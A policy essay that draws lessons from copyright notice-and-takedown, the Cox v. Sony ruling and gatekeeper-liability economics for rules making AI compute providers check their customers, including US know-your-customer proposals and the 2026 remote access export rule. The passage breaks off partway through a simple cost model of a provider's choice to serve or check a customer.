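# What Deputizing Internet Intermediaries Predicts About Making Compute Providers Police AI

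## How the law makes private companies police their customers

An intermediary is a company whose service other people use to act, such as a web host, a search engine, a bank or a cloud provider. The OECD's *The Economic and Social Role of Internet Intermediaries* lists internet access companies, hosts, online marketplaces and search engines as intermediaries. A government deputizes an intermediary when it makes the company detect, report or stop wrongdoing by its users, either by ordering it to or by threatening to hold it responsible for what they did. Internet companies have had such duties since the 1990s, and banks have had them for longer. Governments are now extending them to the companies that rent out the chips for training and running AI.

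The law usually makes a company police its customers because the company is easier to reach than the wrongdoer. Record labels do sue people who share songs illegally, but there are so many of them that suing each one "does little to stem the tide", as Justice Thomas wrote in the U.S. Supreme Court's *Cox Communications, Inc. v. Sony Music Entertainment* (2026). Online crime is even harder to pursue, because the police often lack the expertise and the suspect may live in another country. Kesari, Maya and colleagues (2017) point out in *Precis for Platform Law* that a seller of illegal pharmaceuticals still needs a web host, a payment company and a shipper, much as an honest shop does. Enforcers therefore press those suppliers to cut the seller off, an approach lawyers call deterrence by denial. The seller may never pay a fine, but loses the means to trade.

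Regulators use the method well beyond the internet. *The New Gatekeepers* (Van Loo 2020) describes how US agencies have required Facebook to monitor the privacy safeguards of app developers, and American Express to watch independent debt collectors and call centers for deceptive practices. Van Loo also explains that private enforcers are weaker when they depend on the businesses they police. An auditor works for the firm it audits and can lose the client by being strict. The large companies in Van Loo's cases are mostly customers of the businesses they police, so ending the relationship hurts the policed business more than the enforcer. A compute provider is more like the auditor, because its revenue comes from the customers it would have to refuse.

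The law review article *Private Monitoring of Gatekeepers* describes a further difficulty, which it calls the "monitoring paradox". Governments pick a private company because it can see things officials cannot, but that same advantage lets the company neglect its duties without officials noticing.

### Complaints, searches and identity checks

The lightest duty is to act on complaints. Under the US TAKE IT DOWN Act, a person who finds a real or faked intimate photo of themselves posted without consent can ask the platform to remove it. The platform then has 48 hours to take down the image and any identical copies it knows of. The Federal Trade Commission, the US consumer protection agency, began enforcing this rule in 2026 (FTC, *Take It Down Act enforcement starts now*, 2026).

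A heavier duty requires companies to look for violations before anyone complains. When someone uploads a holiday video with a hit song in the background, for example, software compares the sound with a library of protected recordings and blocks the upload if it finds a match. The EU's Copyright Directive effectively requires such filtering, according to the book chapter *Facts and Where to Find Them* (2020). In *Design Principles for Intermediary Liability Laws*, van Hoboken and Keller (2019) warn that filters handle context badly, such as parody or news reporting. They add that filtering meets less resistance for child sexual abuse images, which are unlawful in every context. A large AI training run, by contrast, is lawful for most customers and unlawful only for some, depending on who they are and what permission they hold, so a provider that correctly recognizes one may still not know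 whether it breaks a rule.

That gap is why governments also want companies to identify and report their customers. Banks, for example, ask new customers for identity documents, keep records and act on suspicious flows of money. This is usually called know-your-customer (KYC), which means checking who a customer is, who owns it and what it wants the service for. Airlines do something similar when they verify passengers' identities and deny boarding. Kesari and colleagues observe that honest customers bear part of the burden, because they also have to produce documents and lose some of their anonymity.

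For AI, policymakers are mostly considering searches and identity checks. In 2024 the US Commerce Department proposed requiring compute providers to identify their foreign customers and report those that train highly capable models (Heim, Fist and colleagues, *Governing Through the Cloud*, 2024). However, the best-studied system for making companies police their customers relies on complaints.

### Notice-and-takedown under section 512

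In 1998 the US Congress passed the Digital Millennium Copyright Act (DMCA). Copyright owners feared mass copying, and internet companies feared lawsuits over what their users posted. Section 512 was part of the compromise, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Supreme Court Limits Secondary Copyright Liability for Internet Service Providers* (2026). It offers companies a safe harbor, a rule that shields an intermediary from liability, in this case for money damages, if it meets stated conditions. To qualify, services that host, cache or link to material must, among other things, run a notice-and-takedown system, in which they remove material after a complaint.

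The U.S. Copyright Office's *Section 512 of Title 17* sets out the procedure in five steps:

1. The copyright owner sends the host a written notice that identifies the work and the offending copy. The sender states a good-faith belief that the use is unauthorized, and swears under penalty of perjury to having authority to act for the owner.
2. The host removes the material, or blocks access to it, "expeditiously". Congress set no number of days, and the Copyright Office expects larger services to move faster than small ones.
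3. The host promptly tells the user who posted the material.
4. The user may send a counter-notice, a formal objection to the removal. It must include a statement, under penalty of perjury, of a good-faith belief that the removal was a mistake. The user also gives a name, address and telephone number and accepts the jurisdiction of a US federal court.
5. The host restores the material no sooner than 10 and no later than 14 business days after it receives the counter-notice, unless the complainant reports having sued.

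A user who is in the right can therefore lose the material for two working weeks after objecting. The complainant also gets a copy of the counter-notice, which includes the user's home address. Few users file one. Platforms' own reports typically show counter-notices in well below 1 percent of copyright claims, according to *Facts and Where to Find Them*.

The law also gives a cautious host an incentive to remove material when a complaint is doubtful. Under *Title 17* of the U.S. Code, a host that removes material in good faith isn't liable to the user, even if the material later proves lawful, so long as the host follows the notice and restoration steps. A complainant who makes a false claim is liable for damages only if they *knowingly* misrepresented the facts. But a host that ignores a valid notice loses its legal protection, and a court can award up to $150,000 per work for willful infringement.

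Researchers call the removal of lawful material over-removal. The equivalent for computing power is refusing or cutting off a lawful customer. Both start with a false positive, which is a lawful customer, job or item that the company wrongly flags as a violation. A false positive can also harm a customer without leading to a refusal. For example, a bank may flag an innocent customer and report the person to the authorities but keep the account open.

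Sources disagree about how common over-removal is. *Facts and Where to Find Them* describes it as a constant by-product of notice-and-takedown. Erickson and Kretschmer (2019), in *Empirical Approaches to Intermediary Liability*, reviewed twenty years of studies and concluded that the potential for abuse is real but probably overstated, and that copyright owners mostly pursue clear piracy and leave users' creative reuse alone. These positions are fairly close, because a system that aims mainly at real pirates can still affect many lawful users when it handles millions of notices.

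Under section 512, a host doesn't have to monitor its users to keep its safe harbor, so it can wait for complaints. The duty to tell the user applies to removals that follow a copyright owner's notice. The U.S. Copyright Office explains that a host acting on its own suspicion can keep its safe harbor without telling the user. A compute provider would mostly have to act on its own suspicion, because a secret training run has no obvious victim who could complain the way a song's owner can. A law that simply copied section 512 would therefore leave a wrongly excluded AI customer without the notice and right of reply that an uploader gets when a copyright owner complains.

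### An internet provider that kept its customers

Cox Communications, the company in the 2026 Supreme Court case, sold internet access to about six million subscribers. Over roughly two years, a firm working for the record labels sent it 163,148 infringement notices. Cox hosted none of the songs, so it had nothing to take down. Its strongest tool was to cut off a subscriber's connection, which could serve a whole household, coffee shop or dormitory.

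Cox rarely terminated subscribers for infringement. Sony said in its brief that Cox had terminated 32 for infringement in the period at issue, and hundreds of thousands for not paying their bills. Cox said in its own brief that its warnings and suspensions had ended 98 percent of the infringement it knew about. Both claims could be true. Cox could not use the safe harbor, because courts had already found that it lacked a reasonable policy for terminating repeat infringers. A jury awarded $1 billion, about $100,000 for each of 10,017 works.

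The U.S. Supreme Court reversed the judgment in March 2026. It held that a provider is liable for a user's infringement only if it intended its service for that purpose, either by encouraging infringement or by selling a service tailored to it. Knowing about the infringement and failing to stop it is not enough. Justice Sotomayor agreed with the outcome but objected that the new rule consigns the safe harbor to "obsolescence", since companies have little need for protection from liability they no longer face. However, the law firm Perkins Coie's *Supreme Court Narrows Contributory Copyright Infringement Liability for Service Providers* (2026) predicts that most companies will keep following the DMCA steps for extra protection.

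The decision concerns only copyright, but it also matters for AI. Rented chips have many lawful uses, so a US government that wants providers to police their customers would be unwise to rely on a general threat of liability for what those customers do. It will probably have to write an explicit duty into law. Researchers did most of their work on takedowns before the ruling, when hosts still believed that ignoring a notice could ruin them. A compute provider under an explicit duty with penalties would face similar pressure, so those studies are a better guide to compute than to the future of copyright.

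Cox is also more like a compute provider than a web host is. A web host can delete one file and leave the rest of the account alone. A compute provider often cannot see in detail what a customer is doing, and its main sanction applies to the customer's whole job or account.

### What a compute provider sells

A compute provider is a company that rents out the chips on which customers train and run AI. As Heim and colleagues describe the business, the provider supplies the building, chips, electricity, cooling and network connections, and the customer connects remotely and runs its own software on the machines. Their definition excludes services that only give access to a finished AI model. It includes companies such as Meta that use their data centers mainly for themselves, so that a developer cannot escape oversight by calling its computing "internal".

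Training a large model means repeatedly adjusting billions of numbers as the model processes text and other data. Each step is simple arithmetic, but there is too much of it for one machine. A job that keeps 10,000 chips busy for 90 days would take a single chip almost 2,500 years. Developers therefore split the work among many chips, which normally sit close together because they must constantly exchange results. According to Heim and colleagues, the largest models of 2024 were trained on clusters of thousands to tens of thousands of chips. OpenAI's GPT-4, released in 2023, took an estimated 90 to 100 days to train, according to Lee's *Today's largest data center can do more than 20 GPT-4-scale training runs* (2025), written for the research group Epoch AI. Epoch AI also reports that training times for leading language models have grown by a factor of about 1.4 a year since 2020.

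Policing AI through compute providers appeals to regulators because a large training run is slow and expensive, and happens in a building that somebody owns. Chips are physical objects that their owner can count, meter and deny to a customer, whereas data and algorithms are easy to copy and hard to count. Providers already collect much of the necessary information for billing. Heim and colleagues add that far fewer companies can host frontier AI work than run banks, and that one provider typically serves several AI developers. They want providers to keep records, verify what customers are doing and, in some cases, cut off those who break the rules. They think a provider could probably tell a large training run from other work without reading the customer's code or data. It would need that access to learn finer details, such as the type of training data.

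A frontier training run is one at or near the largest scale of its day, and that scale rises quickly. Lee calculated in December 2025 that a single Microsoft site in Atlanta could complete around 70 runs the size of GPT-4's in the time the original took. A job that would once have filled a leading data center can now run alongside many others. Developers also use their chips for more than the final run. Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, list the other uses: experiments at various scales, the production of artificial training data, and models that the company never releases. A provider would have to pick out the run that matters from a lot of similar-looking, lawful work.

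Several leading AI developers run their own data centers or have close partnerships with companies that run them. In those cases, the compute provider would be policing itself or a partner in which it has a large stake.

Whether compute providers would make better deputies than web hosts, banks and internet companies have depends partly on who pays for the checks, and whether small providers can afford a cost that a giant would hardly notice. It also depends on how often the checks flag innocent customers, because a startup or university group that wrongly loses access to chips halfway through a project may lose far more than an uploader whose video disappears for two weeks. A third factor is how easily customers can evade the checks. A customer whom one provider turns away might rent through a shell company, split a job into pieces that look harmless, or move to a country with looser rules.

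## What cloud and data center operators are asked to do about AI

In 2023, no US law required cloud companies to verify who was renting their AI chips. The United States had restricted sales of the most advanced chips to China since October 2022, but a Chinese company could still rent the same chips over the internet. *Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers* (Egan and Heim, 2023) proposed closing that gap with identity checks like those banks carry out. US rules have since moved in the same direction, though they single out customers by nationality more than Egan and Heim wanted.

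### Identity checks for the largest customers

Egan and Heim propose that providers check only customers who use more than a set amount of computing power, measured as the total number of calculations the chips perform over the whole job. Providers could estimate this total from the chip-hours on their invoices. Egan and Heim suggested starting at the level required for GPT-4 or Claude 2, two leading models of the time. Only a handful of models would have crossed that threshold. A developer able to spend $50 million on training, as OpenAI is estimated to have done for GPT-4, could also afford the paperwork.

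The provider would track each customer's running total and begin its checks before the customer reached the threshold. Egan and Heim suggest that it might then:

1. Identify the company, with proof of incorporation, a registered address and a list of directors and senior managers.
2. Identify each beneficial owner, the person or company that ultimately owns or controls the customer. Egan and Heim borrow the US Treasury's definition, which covers anyone who exercises substantial control or holds at least 25 percent. The provider would record each person's birth date, nationality, home address and government identity number.
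3. Check these details against government registries, and ask what the computing power is for and whether the customer will sublet it.
4. Watch for changes, such as a customer who planned to run a finished model but seems to be training a new one.
5. Report customers who match a "high-risk" profile to the government, and keep records of whom it served and whom it refused.

The government would write the high-risk profile. Some of the criteria Egan and Heim suggest are easy to apply, such as whether a customer is on the Entity List, the Commerce Department's list of foreign organizations that need a license to receive US technology. Others call for judgment, such as whether a customer's board has "significant ties" to a country of concern, whether its funding is unclear, or whether a senior manager is currently affiliated with a research institution in such a country. A medical AI startup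 in Boston could be reported because its chief scientist also holds a post in Shanghai. The provider would only have to report the startup, but a nervous one might also refuse to serve it.

The number of customers the scheme covers depends on whether the government keeps raising the threshold. Egan and Heim assumed that the computing needed for training would keep doubling every six to 12 months, which would multiply it by 8 to 64 in three years. If the threshold stayed at GPT-4's level, it would soon cover a lot of ordinary commercial development, and the scheme would burden more than the few customers they expected. But developers also learn to get the same abilities from less computing, so if the threshold rises, a model as capable as GPT-4 could later fall below it. Egan and Heim therefore want regular reviews. They also accept that some dangerous models, such as specialized ones for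 chemistry, need so little computing that no sensible threshold would cover them.

The history of banking suggests that a legal duty may change little if regulators don't enforce it. US regulators did not enforce the cash-reporting rules of the Bank Secrecy Act between 1972 and 1985, and few banks complied. After the Bank of Boston received a $500,000 penalty, Egan and Heim write, reports rose sharply, but so did evasion by customers, who split their deposits to stay under the $10,000 reporting threshold. An AI developer could similarly split a training project to stay under a reporting threshold for compute.

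### Four roles for a provider

Heim and colleagues fit these identity checks into a larger plan, in which a compute provider has four roles:

- A *securer* protects the building and the network, so that nobody steals a customer's model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model.
- A *record keeper* stores information about who used how much computing power, which can help investigators after an accident or a crime.
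- A *verifier* actively checks customers' identities and some facts about their work, such as whether a training run has passed the size at which the developer must report it.
- An *enforcer* limits or cuts off access, for example when a developer lacks a license that the law requires.

Customers have good reason to want security, and large providers already spend heavily on it. The other roles put the provider between the customer and the state, and mistakes do more harm as the provider moves from keeping records to enforcing rules. Wrongly cutting off a customer's access stops their work that day, while an error in a usage log may never affect anyone.

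Heim and colleagues treat reporting to the government as a separate duty. In many cases, they would leave the records with the provider, which would hand them over in response to a warrant or after identifying a sanctions violation. For large training runs, regulators might instead require providers to report without being asked. This choice affects honest customers, because records kept by the provider reveal much less about their business plans than records held by the government.

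Heim and colleagues also want providers to identify domestic customers who use frontier-scale computing power, since an American company could train a dangerous model just as a foreign one could. But they warned that some of the measures then under consideration might be too broad and could breach customers' confidentiality.

### US rules before November 2026

American export law had long treated renting a computer differently from buying one. The Bureau of Industry and Security, the Commerce Department office that runs export controls, issued an advisory opinion in January 2009 that put cloud computing outside its regulations. It reaffirmed that view in 2014, according to the law firm Wiley's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026). The Bureau likewise held that a foreigner who used a program on a US server had not received an export, so long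 as the person could not download it and received no code, license key or controlled technology. As a result, a data center could lawfully rent a chip to a company that could not have bought it.

Officials first tried to learn more about these customers. President Biden's Executive Order 14110 of October 2023 called for reports on foreign customers who trained powerful models. This led the Commerce Department to propose a rule on identity checks and training reports in January 2024. Commerce had not finished the rule when Biden left office in January 2025, and President Trump revoked the order on his first day. The revocation removed the basis for the training reports, but the identity checks could survive because they also rest on an order Trump signed in January 2021.

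A week before leaving office, the Biden administration also issued the AI Diffusion Rule, which would have limited the total computing power of the chips most countries could import. Under the rule, a cloud company could face liability for helping a customer break export law. Where that was a risk, the company was supposed to ask whether the customer intended to export the trained model, and apply for a license if necessary, according to Trade Compliance Resource Hub's *U.S. Tightens Controls on Advanced Computing Chips and Global AI Diffusion* (2025). The Trump administration announced in May 2025 that it would not enforce the rule, which was never enforced before then either.

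Customer checks came back in January 2026 as a condition for selling chips to China. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) lets officials review exports of Nvidia's H200 and comparable or weaker chips to buyers in China and Macau case by case, rather than starting from a presumption of denial. The exporter must show that the buyer has "rigorous" know-your-customer procedures to keep military users and other prohibited parties from using the chips remotely. The exporter must also list the intended remote users from China, Russia, Iran and five other places.

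If the buyer rents out the chips, the exporter must also verify that models trained on them will go only to parties listed on the license, unless the Bureau permits otherwise. So the exporter vouches for the buyer, and the buyer vouches for its own customers. The exporter has little independent information about those customers, and it would lose a sale if the buyer's answers about them were unsatisfactory.

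### The remote access rule

The Bureau of Industry and Security released its rule on remote access on November 16, 2026, and the rule took effect three days later. It is an interim final rule, so the agency takes public comments after putting it into force. The Bureau's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026) attributes the text to the Treasury Department and the National Security Council, so the office that has to interpret and enforce the rule did not write it. ("Super Intelligence" is the administration's term for AI.)

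As the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) explains, the rule works through the supply of chips. It does not declare that renting out a chip is an export. Anyone who ships advanced AI chips abroad, or moves them within or between foreign countries, needs a license if they know the chips are going to a data center that will provide a "significant" amount of computing power to companies from China or other listed countries.

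Wiley concludes this narrows the 2009 opinion but does not entirely overturn it. For example, a data center in Virginia that rents chips to a Chinese company appears to remain outside the rule because the chips never leave the United States, but a data center in Malaysia that does the same would need a license once the amount is large enough.

#### How much computing power counts

The amount is 12,000,000 in total processing performance (TPP), the US export-control measure of chip power. A chip's TPP is roughly the number of operations it can perform per second, in trillions, multiplied by the bit length of the numbers used. A chip that performs 1,000 trillion operations a second on 16-bit numbers has a TPP of about 16,000. Chips can usually do about twice as many operations on numbers half as long, so a chip's TPP is similar at both lengths.

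The remote access rule counts the combined TPP of many chips. Perkins Coie's *BIS Publishes Bold New Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Framework*, an analysis of the Diffusion Rule, equates 790,000,000 TPP with roughly 50,000 high-end AI chips. At that ratio, the new threshold is about 760 chips.

That is small by the standards of frontier AI, since a cluster of 760 chips would need more than three years to do the work that 10,000 of them do in 90 days. The rule will therefore affect companies far from the frontier, such as a firm that adapts an existing model or runs a busy chatbot. The Bureau intends some of this breadth because it wants to restrict computing power for running advanced models as well as for training them.

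TPP measures speed, whereas Egan and Heim's threshold measures the total amount of work. A company that rents 700 high-end chips for three years would stay under the Bureau's limit, and one that rents 800 for a week would exceed it. A speed limit is therefore a poor guide to whether someone is training a powerful model, but it is much easier to apply, because the provider can count the chips assigned to a customer and mostly ignore what they are doing.

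Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) explains that the rule adds together the chips at "linked data centers", sites that share resources, balance work between them and copy data as a single system. An operator with two linked sites that each rent 500 chips to Chinese companies is therefore over the threshold.

Whether the rule also combines the computing power of separate customers could matter even more. Wiley describes the threshold as computing power for "an entity", while Morrison Foerster writes of "companies". If the rule does combine them, ten unrelated Chinese customers with 80 chips each would put a data center over the limit, although none of them could train a large model alone. Many neoclouds, newer and usually smaller compute providers that mainly rent out AI chips, could be in that position. Morrison Foerster encourages companies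 to comment on the threshold and how to calculate it, and suggests that operators consider keeping the machines that serve such customers separate from the rest.

#### Which customers count

The rule applies to customers from Macau and from countries under a US arms embargo, which export law calls Country Group D:5. Perkins Coie's account of the Diffusion Rule listed 22 of these countries, including China, Russia, Iran, Cuba and Venezuela. For this purpose, China includes Hong Kong.

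A customer counts if it or its ultimate parent company is headquartered in one of these places. The test therefore covers the Singapore subsidiary of a Chinese company, even if all the subsidiary's staff and users are in Singapore. It does not cover the Shanghai office of a German carmaker. Indirect access counts too, so a data center operator that rents chips to a reseller has to consider the reseller's customers.

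The Bureau expects providers to carry out "robust due diligence" that goes beyond the address of a customer's head office and includes a search for any direct or indirect ownership or control by persons in the listed places. Its summary mentions no minimum share, unlike Egan and Heim's definition, which uses 25 percent. If a Chinese investment fund owned a tenth of a London startup, that stake alone would not make the startup's ultimate parent Chinese, but the provider would have to find it and satisfy itself that nobody in China controls the company. Startups with complicated lists of investors would face more questions than a large company with a public annual report, and providers unable to finish the check would turn some of these startups away.

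#### What a provider has to know

The license requirement depends on "knowledge", which US export regulations define to include awareness of a high probability that something is true. Officials can infer that awareness when a company deliberately avoids finding out, so a data center operator that never asks who owns its customers could still be found to have knowledge.

Copyright law is less strict on both points. A web host can wait for complaints, and after *Cox*, knowledge of infringement alone does not make a provider liable. Under the remote access rule, a provider with the relevant knowledge commits a violation if it goes ahead without a license.

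The duty also continues after the chips arrive. If a data center in Norway buys chips to serve local hospitals and two years later rents 1,000 of them to a Chinese company, the rule requires a license for that change of use, even if the chips' current owner had no part in the original purchase. The rule also applies when the US chips are inside a foreign-made server. Export law often exempts foreign products with only a little American content, but Morrison Foerster notes that this exemption does not apply here when a company knows of the prohibited use.

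#### The exemption for recommender systems

Commercial recommender systems are exempt. These are the programs that online shops and social media companies use to choose which products or posts to show each user. The Bureau considers them a smaller threat to national security. A Chinese retailer could therefore rent 2,000 chips abroad to run its product recommendations.

However, the exemption would require the provider to know what the chips are doing as well as who is renting them, which the chip count had mostly made unnecessary. The retailer might use the same chips to train a language model at night, and researchers have only partly tested how well a provider could distinguish that training from the exempt use from outside.

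#### Deadlines, licenses and penalties

A data center that was already providing this much computing power to covered customers must *obtain* a license within 90 days, by February 17, 2027, or "face future export restrictions", so a provider that applies promptly could still miss the deadline if officials are slow. The Bureau will review applications case by case. Morrison Foerster says the rule contains "contestable assertions" about the legal status of earlier arrangements with such customers, so getting a license may not settle every question about those arrangements. The public can comment until January 19, 2027, two months after the rule took effect.

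The Export Control Reform Act of 2018, the statute behind the rule, allows civil fines of $300,000, adjusted for inflation, or twice the value of the transaction, whichever is greater. For a large order of AI servers, twice the value could be enormous. Willful violations can bring criminal fines of up to $1 million and up to 20 years in prison. Losing access to future chips may worry data center operators just as much, because they compete by offering customers the latest ones.

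A separate part of the rule requires exporters to get a license to send advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, where the Bureau sees a higher risk that chips will reach the wrong users. Shipments to companies with a US headquarters or a US ultimate parent are exempt if the exporter files reports, which are due monthly according to *US curbs China’s remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres* (Stan, 2026). A Malaysian cloud company therefore has to wait for a license before it can receive the chips, while an American competitor operating in Malaysia does not. The American company still needs a license to rent large amounts of computing power to Chinese customers there.

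#### A different choice of customers

Egan and Heim advised against barring all Chinese companies from American cloud services because they feared that US providers would lose business and that China would build its own capacity or find computing power elsewhere. They preferred to monitor large customers and require licenses only for those on the Entity List. They thought renting out computing power suited this approach because a provider can cut off a customer at any time, whereas a chip can't be recalled once it is in China.

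Under the remote access rule, small customers can rent computing power freely and large ones can rent it with a license. But the rule applies according to where a company is based, so an honest Chinese company and a front for the military face the same threshold. It also wouldn't collect much of the information Egan and Heim wanted. If a British or American company trained a dangerous model in an overseas data center, the rule would not require the data center to report the training run. The rule is mainly a way to limit China's access to computing power, and it would do little to help a government worried about AI accidents at home.

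### Congress, California and the European Union

Congress has considered going further. In January 2026, the House of Representatives passed the Remote Access Security Act by a large majority (Li 2026, *US extends AI chip controls to cloud access*). The bill would extend the export-control statute itself to remote access, so officials would no longer have to rely on controlling the movement of chips. That could bring data centers inside the United States under the same controls. If the Senate doesn't pass the bill before the current Congress ends in early January 2027, its supporters will have to reintroduce it.

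In 2024, California's legislature passed SB 1047, which would have required operators of large computing clusters to identify any customer, regardless of nationality, who bought enough computing power to train a very large model. Operators would also have needed the ability to shut down such a customer's work. Governor Newsom vetoed the bill.

The European Union has put its main AI duties on developers rather than compute providers. Its AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses a "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10^25 operations, and requires the developer to notify the European Commission. Heim and colleagues doubt that governments can rely on developers to report on themselves, and criticize the Act for lacking practical measures such as random inspections. A compute provider could help by confirming how much computing power the developer used. This would be a modest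 form of deputizing, because the provider would be checking a number and could leave decisions about the customer to officials.

### How takedown and compute duties differ

The remote access rule gives a compute provider a harder job than a web host has under section 512. The provider may have to trace a customer's shareholders through several countries without a complaint to start from. But it has fewer large customers to check, so it can spend more time on each one, and these companies can usually produce documents.

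The rule gives an excluded customer nothing like the counter-notice, an important protection for uploaders. The exporter or data center needs the license, so the customer can offer more documents and ask the provider to apply, but can't make it do so. If the provider declines the business instead, the customer may have no official decision to challenge.

| | Notice-and-takedown under section 512 | Remote access rule for computing power |
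|---|---|---|
| Who complains | The copyright owner or its agent | Usually nobody; the provider must investigate |
| What the company judges | Whether a complaint about particular material is valid | Where the customer and its ultimate parent are based, who controls them, and how much computing power they use |
| Number of customers | Up to millions of users | Far fewer, mostly companies that rent hundreds of chips or more, plus smaller ones if the rule pools them |
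| Cost of a missed violation | Possible loss of the safe harbor, and up to $150,000 per work for willful infringement | Fines of up to twice the value of the transaction, possible prison for willful violations, and loss of access to new chips |
| Cost of a wrongful refusal | The user's material goes offline, often for at least two working weeks after an objection | The customer loses its chips until it finds another provider, and the provider loses the rent |
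| Right of appeal | A counter-notice, which normally leads to restoration unless the complainant sues | No equivalent of a counter-notice; the customer depends on the provider or exporter to seek a license |

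## The economics of refusing lawful customers and keeping risky ones

A compute provider that rents chips to a medical startup earns the rent, but not the value of what the startup discovers. If the startup turns out to be a front for a banned company, the provider may have to pay the whole fine. Lawyers and economists have studied this mismatch since the 1980s, mostly in accountants, employers and internet companies. Their theory explains why the threat of liability can make a company turn away lawful customers, and simple arithmetic shows why the same threat may barely affect how the company treats its largest customers.

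### When a third party can stop wrongdoing

*Gatekeepers* (Kraakman, 1986) defines gatekeeper liability as liability for private parties who can disrupt misconduct by refusing to cooperate with wrongdoers. For example, an accountant who won't approve a company's books can stop a fraudulent sale of shares without proving anything in court.

In a later survey, *Vicarious and Corporate Civil Liability*, Kraakman (1998) explains that a gatekeeper's success depends partly on its assets and expertise. When the wrongdoing is deliberate, success also depends heavily on how easily the wrongdoer can find a less honest gatekeeper, such as a laxer accountant.

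Lichtman and Posner (2004), in *Holding Internet Service Providers Accountable*, argue for using this kind of liability online. They start with a shop and its delivery driver. If the driver can pay for any accident, and the two can bargain easily, it hardly matters which of them the law holds liable, because they will agree on sensible precautions and divide the cost. But if the driver has no money, or can't be identified because witnesses saw only the van, the shop has little reason to test its drivers or inspect its vans unless the law makes it pay for accidents.

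People who write computer viruses are hard to find and, like the penniless driver, usually can't pay for the harm they cause, which can reach billions of dollars for a single virus. An internet access company can notice strange traffic from a subscriber's computer and slow or cut the connection, so Lichtman and Posner would hold the company partly responsible.

For AI, this argument is strongest when the customer is a front company that could quickly disappear. It is weaker for a well-known developer with a large training budget, which a government can easily find and fine. Lichtman and Posner also assume that the intermediary can pay for the harm, which they acknowledge may be untrue when the harm is catastrophic. If an AI system caused enough damage to bankrupt both its developer and the compute provider, the threat of a later lawsuit would be too weak to deter either of them. A government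 would then have more reason to require checks in advance.

Lichtman and Posner also say that holding telephone companies liable for crank calls would probably be a mistake. A telephone company could deter the calls by watching calling patterns more closely, but this would invade its customers' privacy and interfere with many legitimate calls. A compute provider that read its customers' code to look for forbidden training would create similar problems. Counting chips and asking who owns the customer would be much less intrusive.

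*The Limits of Gatekeeper Liability* (Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, 2017) is more skeptical. It argues that gatekeeper liability is worthwhile only if it and the penalties for wrongdoers together deter misconduct at lower cost than the alternatives, and that lawmakers can rarely show this. By that test, a duty on compute providers is worthwhile only if it stops violations that the developer's own duties would not prevent.

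### Why a liable host removes lawful material

In *Who's Liable for Cyberwrongs*, Hamdani (2002) accepts that internet companies can often stop their users' misconduct cheaply. But he shows that making a company pay for exactly the harm its users cause can still lead it to remove too much content.

His example is a website that displays photographs. Each photograph is worth 200 to the site's owner. One in ten infringes copyright, and each infringing photograph that stays online brings a penalty of 1,000. There are two ways to check the photographs, and both cost 20 per photograph:

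- Filter A catches half of the infringing photographs and removes no lawful ones.
- Filter B catches 60 percent of the infringing photographs, but also removes one lawful photograph in ten.

An owner who runs the site on her own computer and pays the penalties herself chooses filter A, because it leaves her with 120 per photograph on average, compared with 110 under filter B. A hosting company that charges a fixed monthly fee loses nothing when a photograph disappears, so it considers only the cost of the filter and the penalties. These come to 70 under A and 60 under B, so the company chooses B, which saves it 10 but costs the owner 20.

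In principle, the owner could pay the host 15 to use filter A, and both would be better off. Hamdani gives several reasons why such deals often fail. The owner may notice a missing photograph, but can't easily tell which filter the host is using. A host that promises light monitoring gives copyright owners evidence to use against it in court. Competition between hosts helps only a little, because customers care more about price and quality than about monitoring. A host with a reputation for leniency may attract wrongdoers, which raises its legal costs and drives honest customers away.

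Lawyers call it collateral censorship when an intermediary suppresses other people's lawful speech to protect itself. In *Zeran v. America Online* (1997), which Lichtman and Posner quote, a US appeals court warned that liability for defamatory messages would give internet companies the same incentive to remove material before checking it that copyright law gives a cautious host. A newspaper is also liable for what its reporters write, but Hamdani points out that it earns most of the profit from their stories and so has a reason to print them. Wu (2011) argues in *Collateral Censorship and the Limits of Intermediary Immunity* that courts should use the problem of collateral censorship to decide how far an intermediary's legal protection extends.

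The Hoover Institution's *Who Do You Sue* adds the constitutional concern that governments can get around limits on their own power by having platforms censor for them. That concern applies only loosely to renting chips, which isn't usually a form of speech. The economic problem applies more directly because, like a platform, a compute provider is penalized for a bad customer but doesn't receive the full value of a good one.

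Lichtman and Posner reply that Hamdani is describing ordinary commerce, since sellers rarely capture everything a purchase is worth to the buyer. They think the problem is that going online also benefits other people, including friends and merchants, and that the remedy is a subsidy rather than immunity from liability. Restaurants bring business to neighboring shops, but nobody suggests exempting them from health inspections. They also expect liable companies to charge risky users more, so the users who leave will mostly be the ones who cause trouble.

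This reply only partly answers Hamdani. In his example, the host's choice of filter harms its own customer, so the problem would exist even if nobody else benefited from the photographs. Higher prices wouldn't solve it if customers couldn't see which filter they were paying for. But the idea of a subsidy is useful for compute, where the cost of a check can determine whether a provider serves a small customer at all.

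One of the other remedies Hamdani considers is lower penalties, which work well only if the company loses money each time it removes something. For example, if the host received a tenth of the site's revenue, a penalty of no more than 200 would lead it to choose filter A. Compute providers are more like this host than the one with a fixed fee, because they lose rent whenever they refuse a customer.

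The government could also specify the checks, as it does when it requires shops to ask for identification before selling alcohol. A company that has done what the law requires gains nothing by being stricter. But Hamdani warns that companies unsure of what courts will demand tend to be too strict. The remote access rule's call for "robust due diligence" is vague enough that it could make companies overcautious in this way. A published list of required documents would probably lead to fewer refusals.

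A third option is to punish companies only for violations they know about. This mostly prevents over-removal, but it also gives companies a reason not to look for violations. The remote access rule's broad definition of knowledge weakens that incentive.

### One provider and three customers

A simple model shows how these incentives might affect a compute provider. The provider will serve a customer without a check if

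**m > q × d × L**

Here *m* is the margin, or the profit the provider expects from the customer, *q* is the chance that the customer is a violator, *d* is the chance that officials catch a violation, and *L* is what the provider loses if they catch one.

Suppose one customer in a thousand is a violator, officials catch half of all violations, and the penalty is $50 million. The remote access rule could lead to a fine of that size for a $25 million order of servers. The expected penalty for serving a customer is 0.1% × 50% × $50 million, or $25,000.

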